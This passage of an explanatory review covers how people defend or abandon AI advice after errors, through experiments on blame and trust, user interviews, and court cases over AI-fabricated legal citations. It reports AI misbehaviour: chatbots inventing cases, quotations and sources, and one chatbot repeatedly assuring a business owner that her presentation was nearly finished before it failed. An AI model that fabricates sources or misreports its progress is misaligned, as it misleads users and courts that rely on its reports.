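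Laplace's rule, applied earlier to an adviser's record, gives a rough estimate of that chance. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt will work is 1/(*n* + 2). That is 1 in 6 after four failures and 1 in 11 after nine, which is still high enough to justify another prompt. She breaks even at ten failures. An onlooker might think she could not let go if she entered a tenth prompt, but it would be a reasonable bet. The calculation doesn't include the time she has already spent, and she is escalating only if she lets that time influence her.

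The calculation assumes that the tests will catch a faulty function. If they might miss one, she also risks accepting code that only looks right with each new attempt, so she should stop sooner. The calculation also assumes that the failures show only that the task is hard. If the chatbot keeps making the same mistake, she has good reason to expect the next attempt to fail too.

### Abandoning an AI after a mistake

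People also give up on automated advisers too easily. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it forecast better than a human. They called this algorithm aversion. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, so avoiding the algorithm was likely to cost them money.

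The University of Wisconsin's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice* describes research in which people were quick to reject a machine's advice after it made a mistake but forgave a human for the same mistake.

*How do people react to AI failure?* (Jones-Jang and Park, 2023) reports two experiments. In the first, 541 American adults read about a patient who died after brain surgery or a plaintiff who lost a lawsuit over stolen savings. Some read that a human surgeon or jury was responsible, and others that an "AI Robot" was. On a five-point scale, people rated the outcome's fairness at 2.28 when it came from the AI and 2.72 when it came from humans.

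Jones-Jang and Park found evidence that people judged the AI more harshly because it seemed to have performed less consistently than they expected of a machine, but more leniently because they thought it had less control over the outcome. The first effect was stronger overall.

Every story ended badly, with no version in which the patient lived or the plaintiff won, so the experiment can't separate a reaction to failure from a general objection to using AI for the job. Someone may, for example, think it unfair for a robot jury to decide a lawsuit at all, whichever side wins. The participants also had not chosen the AI or acted on its advice, so they had no decision of their own to defend.

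Whether it makes sense to quit using an AI after a mistake depends on how much the user already knew about its accuracy. Suppose an AI has been right on 18 of 20 questions and a colleague on 16 of 20. Laplace's rule puts their chances of being right next time at 19/22 (86%) and 17/22 (77%). If the AI then makes another mistake, its chance falls to 19/23 (83%), which is still higher than the colleague's, so dropping it would be an overreaction. But if an AI gets the first question it is ever asked wrong, its estimated chance of getting the next one right is only 1 in 3, and a user with another adviser has good reason to switch.

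An apology can restore some of the lost trust, although its timing seems to matter. Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner tested this in 2015 with a robot guide in a simulated office evacuation. Apologising immediately after a mistake did little to restore people's trust, but an apology worked when it came later, as the robot asked people to follow it again.

Chatbots usually apologise as soon as a user points out an error. In the evacuation experiment, an immediate apology was less effective than a later one. But a chat differs from an evacuation, and the researchers measured whether people would follow the robot again, not whether they defended having followed it. An apology from a chatbot might make its answer harder to defend, because the user can no longer cite the chatbot in support of it.

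### Which reaction to expect

The same person can show both escalation and algorithm aversion, because people escalate over a decision they have made and become averse to an adviser. An accountant might decide never to use a chatbot again and still defend the figure it gave her for last year's accounts. Giving up the chatbot is easy, but to give up the figure she would have to tell a client and correct the accounts. In most experiments on algorithm aversion, people could drop the algorithm without withdrawing anything.

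Which reaction prevails probably depends a good deal on how visible the error is. People who watch an algorithm's forecasts can compare each one with what happened. Jones and colleagues found that without feedback, a model's bad record hardly affected whether students followed it. Staw's students were in between, because they knew that their division was losing money but not that choosing it had been a mistake. Persistence is easiest to justify in cases like theirs. People can always say that a business plan recommended by an AI needs another year, but they can't defend a book that an AI invented in the same way.

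The effect of having chosen the AI is less clear. Self-justification theory predicts that people who chose the tool themselves will defend its mistakes more, but attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have given only mixed support for this. Choosing an AI could also have the opposite effect. Someone who chose it because she expected near-perfect answers may be more disappointed by an error than a colleague who expected little and used it because her manager told her to.

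Making work public should encourage persistence by making it harder to back down. Lawyers who have filed a false citation, for example, have to correct it in front of a judge. Dorison and colleagues did not find an effect of being observed, but this is only weak evidence against the idea, because their observer was an anonymous stranger and participants who stopped the project did not have to retract anything they had said. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger found that accountable people think up more defences of a view they have already committed to, which suggests that publication could matter more when the author must also answer for the work.

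### Who gets the blame

People who drop a wrong answer still have to explain how it got into the work, and they may be less willing to blame the AI than one would expect. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. An investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The story did not indicate which member had caused it.

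Participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how responsible one human member of a team was. In some versions that human was the participant, and in others another employee. The other team member was either an AI system or a second human.

| Experiment and mistake | Whose responsibility people rated | Rating when the teammate was an AI | Rating when the teammate was human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | Their own | 48 | 41 |
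| 2: falsified finances | An employee's | about 65 | 51 |
| 2: filing error | An employee's | 65 | 54 |
| 3: lending too much | Their own | 59 | 48 |
| 4: discrimination | An employee's | 64 | 55 |
| 4: discrimination | Their own | 56 | 45 |

In every comparison, people assigned more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was another human. They did so even when rating themselves, although in the fourth experiment they were more lenient towards themselves than towards a stranger. In the first experiment, the average rating that people working with an AI gave themselves was still slightly below the middle of the scale, so on average they did not take most of the responsibility.

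Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy. In the second experiment, people saw the human as freer to act independently than the AI, and this difference statistically accounted for a little under half of the shift in responsibility. The researchers measured these perceptions but did not vary them, so people may have first decided who was responsible and then rated autonomy to match. In the fourth experiment, beliefs about the AI's mental abilities did not explain the effect.

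Participants may also have disagreed about what the question meant, which the averages would not show. In the case of falsified finances, ratings were about twice as spread out when the teammate was an AI than when it was human (a standard deviation of 23 against 11). Suppose that just over a quarter of people think software cannot be responsible for anything and assign all responsibility to the human. If everyone else answers as they would for two humans, the average is about 65 and the standard deviation about 23, very close to the actual results. The effect might therefore come from that minority, while most people divide responsibility as usual. The individual ratings would show whether this is the case.

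The researchers did not register their predictions in advance, and both the mistakes and the bank were imaginary. No participant had approved a bad loan or faced dismissal for it, so accepting responsibility on a slider had no consequences for them. People who have made a serious mistake in real life have much stronger reasons to blame the AI. But if their colleagues judge them as these participants did, blaming the AI will not help them much, and they may have more to gain by insisting that the answer was right.

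The results are compatible with those of Jones-Jang and Park, even though people in that study judged an AI's failure more harshly than a human's. In both studies, people saw the AI as less in control or less free to act than a human. When the AI worked alone, that perception only softened a harsh judgement, but when it had a human teammate, people could hold the teammate responsible.

Even people who want to learn from a failure may correct the wrong thing. In Parakh and Feigh's *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), 26 people played six rounds of a naval battle game. Each player had five aircraft and up to seven minutes, and decided every minute how many to send to defend their own carrier or attack the enemy's. One AI recommended how many to use in defence, and another how many in attack. Players saw their final score only when the round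 ended.

The score depended mainly on the timing of the defence and less on the timing of the attack. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several together as soon as the enemy appeared. Yet after scoring zero in a round, players often kept the same approach to defence and delayed their attack in the next round. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser.

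That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the researchers inferred blame from what players changed. A player might have suspected the defence adviser but, not knowing what to do instead, held back some aircraft from the attack as a precaution. Every player had two advisers and a delayed score, so the researchers can't show that either caused the confusion. There were only 26 players, and a larger group might show different patterns.

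This difficulty is familiar from ordinary work with AI. Suppose an analyst uses one AI tool to collect figures and another to write the report, and a client complains a month later that the conclusion is wrong. The first tool had misread a figure, but the analyst may rewrite her instructions to the writing tool because the conclusion is the part she can see. Her next report could repeat the error even though she accepted the complaint and tried to fix the problem.

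## What users say about AI errors in interviews and surveys

In most experiments on blame and persistence, people reacted to imaginary companies or rigged advice. Interviews and surveys cover AI mistakes in people's own work and lives, but researchers can seldom check these accounts. People in these studies usually admit the error but defend their decision to use the AI or keep using it.

### Carrying on after a serious error

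*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a study of 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used AI chatbots every day. Between April and June 2025, the researchers, from Google and the company Gemic, collected diaries from the participants, interviewed them and observed them at home and at work.

One of them, a business owner the study calls Rhonda, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors on a short deadline. It agreed and told her several times that the work was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. Even so, she said, "it wasn't like I'm not going to use it anymore". She believed that AI had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult, and had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%.

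Beacock and colleagues found that even consequential errors did little to change how people used AI if they felt it had expanded what they could do. But the study recruited only daily users, which excluded anyone who had quit after a bad mistake. Participants also described their gains and their continued use in the same interviews, so it is unclear which led to the other. Rhonda, one of the participants, may have kept using AI because of what it had done for her, or she may have come to value it more after deciding to keep it, as dissonance theory would predict. Beacock and colleagues also caution that feeling more capable may not bring lasting or material benefits.

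*In ChatGPT they trust* (2025) reports interviews with 20 university students in Hong Kong, most of whom used ChatGPT to relieve themselves of the burden of learning. Some knew that it makes things up and that they might now have to cross-check its output, but they kept relying on it. The study suggests that they saw ChatGPT as something like an agent, which may have encouraged emotional trust. A simpler explanation may be that checking a draft was still less work than writing one.

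A respondent quoted in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) said that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI". Whether it does depends on how long checking takes and how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a report takes two hours to write by hand. An AI drafts it in 5 minutes but gets one draft in five wrong, and a 25-minute check catches every error. If the user writes the report by hand whenever the draft is wrong, the average time is 5 + 25 + 0.2 × 120 = 54 minutes. With these drafting and checking times, the AI would save time if it got fewer than three drafts in four wrong.

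Skipping the check can be reasonable too. It saves an average of 49 minutes per report, 25 of checking and 24 of rewriting. With one draft in five wrong, skipping is worthwhile as long as an undetected mistake wastes less than 49/0.2 = 245 minutes, or about four hours.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used AI, 49% said that fabricated answers had not changed their trust in it, while 31% had lost a good deal of trust. A quarter said they decided whether to check an answer by considering how serious a mistake would be. One respondent said they trusted the information 100% when it was fine to be wrong, but only 70–80% when it had to be correct. This is sound as a rule for deciding when to check, but it makes no sense as a literal estimate of accuracy, because an answer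 is equally likely to be true whatever depends on it.

Rhonda's decision to keep using chatbots may be sound for the same reason, but that does not justify having relied on a chatbot's assurances until ten hours before the meeting. People who say "It's still worth using" are defending the tool, and they can easily mistake this for a defence of how they used it.

### What people would tell a manager

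In *Would I regret being different?*, 245 people in Britain imagined being a new employee at a consulting firm. In the story, they wrote a market report with help from either an AI tool or a senior analyst, and the client was disappointed. Participants then wrote what had influenced the decision and how they would justify it to their manager. The researchers sorted the answers into themes, and one answer could fall under several.

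Respondents' most common answers about what to tell the manager were that they would learn from the experience (98 answers), that they had overestimated the AI (97) or the analyst (91), and that they took responsibility (91). Some mentioned their own lack of competence (60) or said they had followed their co-workers (55).

These totals combine the 120 people whose character used AI with the 125 whose character asked the analyst. If everyone who said they had overestimated their adviser meant the one in their own story, 81% of the AI group and 73% of the analyst group gave this explanation. People seem to give it almost as often after bad advice from a human.

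When asked what had influenced the decision, people cited what was normal at the firm in 61 answers. One person reasoned that AI must be standard practice because everyone else was using it. In another 47 answers, people defended the decision as a good one. They included the person who suspected poor prompting.

None of these reasons can have led to the decision, because it was already fixed in the story. Participants knew this and were playing a part, so they were not confabulating. Still, they had little trouble finding plausible reasons for a choice that was not theirs, and they did not have to justify it to a real manager.

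When the firm usually asked an analyst, people whose character had used AI reported about 1.1 points more regret on a five-point scale than those whose character had not. The gap was only about 0.6 points when the firm usually used AI. Knowing that AI use was common may therefore ease people's regret as well as give them an excuse.

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, looked at reactions to different kinds of error. They showed 162 people three conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, caught a chatbot's mistake and the chatbot apologised and corrected it. The researchers then coded what people wrote about each mistake:

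| Reaction | Wrong reservation time | Career advice based on gender stereotypes | Invented citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blamed the user's input or behaviour | 11.8% | 10.3% | 4.1% |
| Called the error minor | 18.0% | 40.0% | Not listed |
| Called the error major | 9.2% | 19.0% | 8.3% |

People blamed the user least for the invented citation, the mistake she could have done least to prevent. An unclear request might well lead to confusion over time zones, but an ordinary request for a source doesn't excuse making one up. This suggests that some people judged each case on its merits.

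Participants disagreed about the chatbot's career advice. Alice had said she liked problem solving and teamwork, and the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching. One participant thought she was "overly sensitive" to object, and another called the answer blatant sexism. Someone who calls this error minor may sincerely believe it wasn't an error. None of the participants had relied on the chatbot, so they had no decision of their own to defend. People who have relied on such an answer might be quicker to call the error minor.

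### Telling sound reasons from rationalizations

Apart from accepting responsibility, users in these studies gave six types of explanation. Any of them can be true. Whether an explanation is a rationalization depends on what the person knew and did at the time, so it can't be judged from the wording alone.

| Explanation | When it is a sound reason | What would suggest a rationalization |
|---|---|---|
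| "Everyone used it" | Colleagues had used the tool successfully for similar work | The person learned what colleagues did only after the error |
| "I prompted it badly" | A clearer request produces the right answer | The AI makes the same mistake however anyone asks |
| "I expected too much of it" | The person had good reason to expect better | The person already doubted the answer when handing it in |
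| "It was a small mistake" | Little depended on it | The person would call it serious if a colleague had made it |
| "It's still worth using" | The benefits exceed the cost of errors, including unnoticed ones | The person counts the successes and forgets the failures |
| "I never trusted it" or "The decision was mine" | The person checked the answer before using it | The person used the answer without checking it |

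The last type is the hardest to judge. Sal, an American medical student in the study by Beacock and colleagues, asked a chatbot for investment advice and noticed only after a long exchange that it had made up a key figure. He laughed about it afterwards and said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

Sal may be right that he distrusted the AI. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students said they had little trust in AI because of its hallucinations, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, yet they relied on it heavily. But someone who distrusts a figure has a reason to look it up before discussing it at length, and Sal described his distrust only after the error, when it was also the most comfortable thing to say.

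Some people offer no defence. *Offloading Score* (2026) examined a group who relied heavily on an AI tool for a programming task and remembered little about the result. In four of the group's seven survey responses, people said they could have done the task alone but used the tool out of habit or to save time. In later interviews about their wrong answers, users said they had not known what the AI had put into the program, or had asked for a "typical" version of a feature and never checked what they got. These accounts are more believable than most because they make the speaker look careless.

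### "I always check"

Professionals often say the AI only advises them. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 doctors training as general practitioners in Germany. One said of an AI's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it". Fourteen said the decision remained with the doctor, and twelve said they compared AI answers with guidelines or standard reference works. Three acknowledged that an AI's answer had strongly influenced them or come close to doing so.

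A doctor who reads an AI's wrong diagnosis, changes her mind and signs the form can still truthfully say "I make the decision." Some physicians in the dermatology experiment similarly gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one.

The trainees could report only the influence they had noticed, and people often cannot observe what has shaped their judgements. Five said they had come across few or no fabricated answers in their work. They may have encountered fewer than their colleagues or failed to recognise them, and a researcher cannot tell which from an interview. Another trainee pointed out that noticing an error takes "a certain amount of knowledge". A respondent in the survey by Ryser and colleagues said of such errors, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

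Survey results also differ on how many people check AI output. Ryser and colleagues found that 38% of users said they always verified it, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% said they checked some of the time, 39 people said never and 14 said always. Those figures imply about 1,000 respondents, which would put the "always" group at around 1.4%. The two surveys reached different people, but differences in wording probably explain much of the gap. Some of the people who told Ryser and colleagues that they always verified also admitted to accepting AI-written summaries uncritically.

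"Checking" can also mean many things. In *Understanding Student Use of Large Language Models Across Computer Science Subfields* (2026), between 93% and 100% of the students who used AI, depending on the assignment, reported at least one way of verifying its output. The most common was "manual reasoning", which can mean anything from working through the code line by line to deciding that it looks right. People may also overrate how well they check. On one problem in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), 80.0% of participants were confident that they could prove a solution correct, but 47.8% had the correct answer.

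Users don't always describe their own behavior favorably. In *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026), 61.4% of students admitted that they had not verified the AI's output at all on their first team assignment. Such admissions are probably true, because they don't make the person look good.

The opposite statement, "I always check," is weaker evidence. Suppose 30 out of 100 users check nearly every answer and all of them say so, while 28 of the other 70 (40%) falsely say the same. Hearing the statement should then raise the chance that a user checks nearly every answer from 30% to about 52%.

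Records of behaviour would be more conclusive, but researchers have rarely compared them with what the same people say about their checking. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) used a suitable design, coding how closely biologists inspected AI-produced results and comparing the resources they used with those they said they relied on. But counting inspections does not show whether the biologists caught any errors.

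People appear to open few sources, based on the available logs. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems and recorded their mouse movements. With ChatGPT, the students hovered over about 22% of references and clicked on about 12%, and no other system had higher rates. They were still satisfied with most of the answers. But ChatGPT gave about 9.5 references per answer, so if the 12% is a share of all references, students opened about one per answer, which may sometimes be enough. Students who already knew an answer, such as why leaves change colour, had no need to open any.

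People also check AI answers more or less for reasons they cannot report. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. When the screen showed the AI's uncertainty about each step of its reasoning, people searched the web and opened links less. Each participant saw only one version of the screen, so none could have known that it affected how much they checked.

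Better comparisons between what people say and what they do exist for AI use in general. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people described how they used AI and then donated their chat histories. Having the AI make decisions ranked third in their own accounts but first in the histories. They found the reports based on their histories accurate and often surprising, which suggests that many had misjudged their habits rather than hidden them. The same method could test only some claims about checking AI answers, because chat histories don't show a search in another window or a call to a colleague.

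## Court filings and public cases in which AI-derived work was defended

Judges, unlike interviewers, can order someone to explain an AI error in writing, compare the explanation with the documents, and penalise a false one. Court filings are dated and mostly public, so anyone can see how a lawyer's account changed after each challenge.

### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting these cases in April 2025. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, he mostly limits his database to decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) reports a total of 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

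The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, and Charlotin had logged 117 cases for the unfinished fourth quarter. He mostly credits better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. But errors may also have become harder to spot. In 933 of the matters Demir counted (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a claim it did not support. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A quick search will usually expose a case that does not exist, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it was misrepresented, and until then the lawyer has more room to defend the citation.

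Many of the people involved are not lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally classes 64 of 100 entries as people or companies representing themselves and 18 as lawyers or their firms. Lee warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI or acted dishonestly.

### Vouching for invented cases

The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury on a flight, and the airline replied that he had missed a two-year deadline. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Mata's lawyers answered with a brief citing six court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find the opinions, and Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them.

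In Mata v. Avianca, the plaintiff's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had generated. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases in it was real, and it had said yes. Like the Texas instructor, he had checked ChatGPT's output only by asking ChatGPT again. The lawyers did not admit using ChatGPT until more than two months after the airline first objected.

Judge Castel fined the lawyers $5,000 for acting in bad faith. According to Restrepo and colleagues, he penalized them for avoiding contrary information and continuing to vouch for the cases after he had questioned them, not for using ChatGPT. Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had come clean early on.

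The lawyer who did the research said he had not known that ChatGPT could invent a case, which was believable in early 2023. Restrepo and colleagues think this defence has been much weaker since 2024, when the American Bar Association and several state bars began telling lawyers to learn what these tools get wrong.

### A defence with new inventions in it

Two years later, a New York lawyer filed a brief containing an AI-invented case and several AI-invented quotations in a dispute over a $13 million loan guarantee. His later brief arguing that he should not be punished for them also relied on AI-invented material (Justice Joel Cohen, *Ader v Ader*, 2025).

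When the other side pointed them out, he neither admitted nor denied using AI. He said he had accidentally put quotation marks around passages "intended as paraphrases". But the passages contained bracketed words and the note "citation omitted", which writers use to mark changes to a real quotation and have no reason to use in a paraphrase. His explanation could not account for these, so it was almost certainly false, though he may have believed it.

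When the other side asked for sanctions, the lawyer filed a reply that cited four authorities that did not exist and seven quotations that did not appear in the cases he cited. In the same brief he "vehemently" denied using "unvetted AI" and complained that his opponent had offered no forensic analysis. At the hearing in September 2025, he first maintained that the cases were "not fabricated at all". Cohen asked how a nonexistent citation could have got into the first brief without AI, and the lawyer conceded that he had used it.

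He then said that newly hired staff had assured him every quotation was accurate, and that he had spotted one invented citation himself and told them to remove it, but they had left it in. He also said that he had never denied using AI, only using unvetted AI, and that he had not been contrite at first because he thought the opposing firm was retaliating against him.

Some of these explanations may be true at the same time. The lawyer called the sanctions motion "a minimal matter" compared with his other work, and haste would explain the second set of errors. He may just have kept using the quickest tool available, though this may look like escalation of commitment. The distinction between AI and unvetted AI is harder to accept because, as Cohen told him, citing cases that don't exist is what unvetted AI means. Cohen ordered the lawyer and his clients to pay the other side's related costs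 and had the decision sent to disciplinary bodies in two states.

Other lawyers have repeated the error after a warning. An Alabama lawyer promised that it would not happen again and then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence", according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. In a New York foreclosure case, a lawyer cited more fake authorities after learning of the problem, and the court fined him $7,500 and his client $2,500, according to Hinshaw, the law firm on the winning side.

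### Removing the quotation marks

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a lawyer admitted using AI and then defended what it had written. He had filed a brief in Delaware's Court of Chancery on 22 January 2026. Five days later, his opponents reported that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal claims. The next day, he acknowledged that he had revised the brief with AI and had not verified the citations. He blamed that failure on a paralegal's review and filed a corrected version.

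The corrected brief no longer had the false quotation marks, but it still contained the false claims. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* (2002) for the principle that fiduciaries' financial stakes almost always align with those of the entities they serve. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, found no such principle in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit.

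When his opponents objected again, the lawyer wrote that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". He complained that they should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court, and accused them of seeking a "litigation advantage". Will answered that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer submits false citations.

In July, the Delaware Chancery Court judge ordered the Richards Layton & Finger attorney to explain under oath why he had removed the quotation marks but kept the claims, and whether he had read the opinions himself at that point. He and his firm apologised and asked her not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. In November she fined him $2,500 but did not fine the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

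Inexperience with AI is an unlikely explanation. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal. He may have reread the AI's summaries and been sincerely persuaded that the cases supported him. He may also have fixed only what he could in a day, or decided that admitting more would hurt his clients. On 2 February the court accepted the clients' position on the underlying point, even though the brief had misstated the law.

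Other people have also stopped claiming that a court said what they quoted and argued instead that they described the law correctly. In *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock*, a 2025 case also before Will, a man representing himself insisted that he had paraphrased some of his quotations but that the principles were right. She wrote that she would have been inclined to let him try again if he had been forthright, but he had "doubled down". A New York judge rejected a lawyer's affidavit that called his mistakes harmless, partly on the grounds that the legal principles were correct.

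Cohen acknowledged that a few of the fake quotations in *Ader* were arguably accurate statements of law, but he thought this made them more dangerous. If a fake case supports something uncontroversial, neither the judge nor the other side has much reason to look it up, and the citation may end up in a ruling that later courts rely on.

### The explanations lawyers give

404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* draws on court records from dozens of American cases in which lawyers formally explained themselves or apologised. The lawyers most often blamed their assistants.

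| Explanation | Example | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else drafted it | A Florida lawyer hired a freelance paralegal and did not review the authorities in the draft | Drafts and messages between them |
| Illness or grief | A New York lawyer said her husband's recent death had affected her concentration | Dates of the events and the filing |
| Too little time | An Indiana lawyer had three days to file a brief | The court's timetable |
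| Faulty technology | A New York lawyer reported malware and said the cases he filed differed from those he had prepared | Saved versions of the document |
| Ignorance of AI | A California lawyer said he had not known that AI often invents sources | Earlier warnings and training |

In all of these explanations, the lawyers concede that the citations were wrong and argue only about who or what was responsible. In *Leiske*, by contrast, the lawyer admitted responsibility for some errors but insisted that the substance was sound. A study that counted every excuse as a rationalization of an AI error would therefore greatly exaggerate how often lawyers defend the AI's answer itself.

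Judges check these explanations when they can. One lawyer told the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana that he had been in hospital from 2 to 8 May. The court noted that he filed the brief on 27 May, two and a half weeks after he came out. The dates weaken his explanation but don't disprove it, because an illness can affect someone's work long after they leave hospital.

Blaming an assistant rarely removes the lawyer's responsibility, because the lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it. Will wrote that counsel could not meet this duty by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". A supervising lawyer in the New York courts said that an associate who no longer worked at the firm had broken its rules if she had used AI. His account may be accurate, but she had less opportunity to dispute it after leaving.

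Lawyers have a better case when they blame a specialist legal tool. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026) describes eight fake citations that came from one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools". Demir cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some marketed as free of hallucinations, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. A lawyer who believed the marketing had some reason to trust the tool, but could still have checked the citations.

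Some people deny that they used AI at all. In a Michigan federal case described by Reason (2025), a defendant representing himself filed papers with dozens of fake or misrepresented cases after the judge had already warned him about his citations. He blamed editing errors and stylistic mistakes. Careless editing can garble a case name or page number, but it is a poor explanation for dozens of bad authorities. The judge found that he had broken the rules and decided to fine him.

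Investigations occasionally establish that an explanation was knowingly false. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who filed invented quotations and then told the court that he had submitted a draft by mistake, without disclosing that the errors came from an AI platform. The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility found that he had knowingly and intentionally violated his duty of candour, which makes his account a strategic excuse rather than a sincere rationalization. Most court decisions don't determine whether an explanation was sincere, because a judge can penalise a lawyer for failing to check a citation without deciding what the lawyer believed.

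### Prompt admission

In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, a patent lawyer in Delaware used AI to draft parts of a brief and missed a one-page section when he edited it, so the brief proposed the wrong definition of some disputed terms. When he discovered the mistake, he told the opposing lawyers and proposed a correction, and the two sides informed the court together. In August 2026, Judge Choe-Groves declined to punish him, writing that he had taken full responsibility, had not been evasive and had disclosed the errors quickly.

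Even he played down the errors somewhat. He argued that he had broken no rule and compared his mistakes to legal positions that a court does not adopt. But Choe-Groves noted that his opponents had spent time answering arguments that both sides then had to withdraw. She also distinguished *Mata* because he had cited no invented cases. The leniency he received may therefore owe as much to the kind of error as to his honesty. The case still counts against the claim by Restrepo and colleagues that in "every documented instance" the lawyer's response made matters worse.

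Similarly, in another Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third was a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A Connecticut judge noted a lawyer's remorse and fined him $500, as Sawicki (2025) reports in *Conn. Atty Fined $500 For AI-Generated Errors In Wage Suit*. By contrast, a Florida appeals court fined an unapologetic lawyer and referred him to the bar, according to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

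These outcomes don't show how much an apology helps, because the cases also differed in other ways. The Florida lawyer's filings contained at least 46 hallucinations, and the local lawyer in Delaware had played a smaller part than his colleagues. An apology also doesn't guarantee leniency. The California lawyer who said he had not known about invented sources accepted responsibility too, and the appeals court fined him $10,000, a record at the time. A fair comparison would need lawyers who had made similar errors in similar courts but responded differently.

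### Two kinds of case outside the law

In 2025 Deloitte Australia corrected a report it had written for the federal employment department, under a contract worth about A$440,000, after an academic found that the report cited works that did not exist. In the corrected version, the firm disclosed that it had used generative AI. It also agreed to repay part of its fee. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

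The claim that the corrections changed nothing can be reasonable. The report dealt with a computer system used to penalise welfare recipients. If consultants reached their conclusions by examining the system, and someone later added academic references for support, removing the false ones would leave the conclusions intact. But in that case the report had presented the references as evidence when they never were. If the conclusions did depend on the academic work, losing part of it should have weakened at least some of them. One test is to ask, for each recommendation, what finding in the literature would have led the authors to drop it. If there is none, they are right that the corrections changed nothing, but they can't also say that research supports their advice.

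An organisation can keep acting on an AI's answer after the people involved have stopped believing it, without necessarily defending the error. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after facial-recognition software matched his driving licence photograph to a still from a shop's security video. By his account, he held the still next to his face during questioning, and a detective remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. The police still held him until that evening, about 30 hours after his arrest. The detective may have had no power to release him or may have thought other evidence still pointed to him.

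Bureau of AI also lists a lawsuit by a Nebraska man who accuses a Kentucky detective of arresting him based solely on facial recognition. In November 2026, Bureau of AI reported that a judge had let the suit proceed, which means only that a court will hear the accusation.

### What case records leave out

Case records cover only people who got caught. A lawyer who finds a fake citation and deletes it before filing leaves no trace. If a lawyer withdraws one a day after filing, the judge may give it no more than a passing mention, and Charlotin's database excludes such cases.

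Published decisions can make defensive behaviour seem far more common than it is. Suppose 1,000 lawyers put fake citations in their briefs, and 800 quietly correct them before anyone complains. Opponents challenge the other 200, of whom 100 admit the error at once and 100 defend it. Judges then write detailed decisions about 20 of those who admitted it and 80 of those who defended it. Anyone reading these 100 decisions would find that 80% of the lawyers had defended the error, although only 10% of the original 1,000 had. These numbers are invented. The real ones are unknown because there is no count of lawyers who quietly corrected their mistakes.

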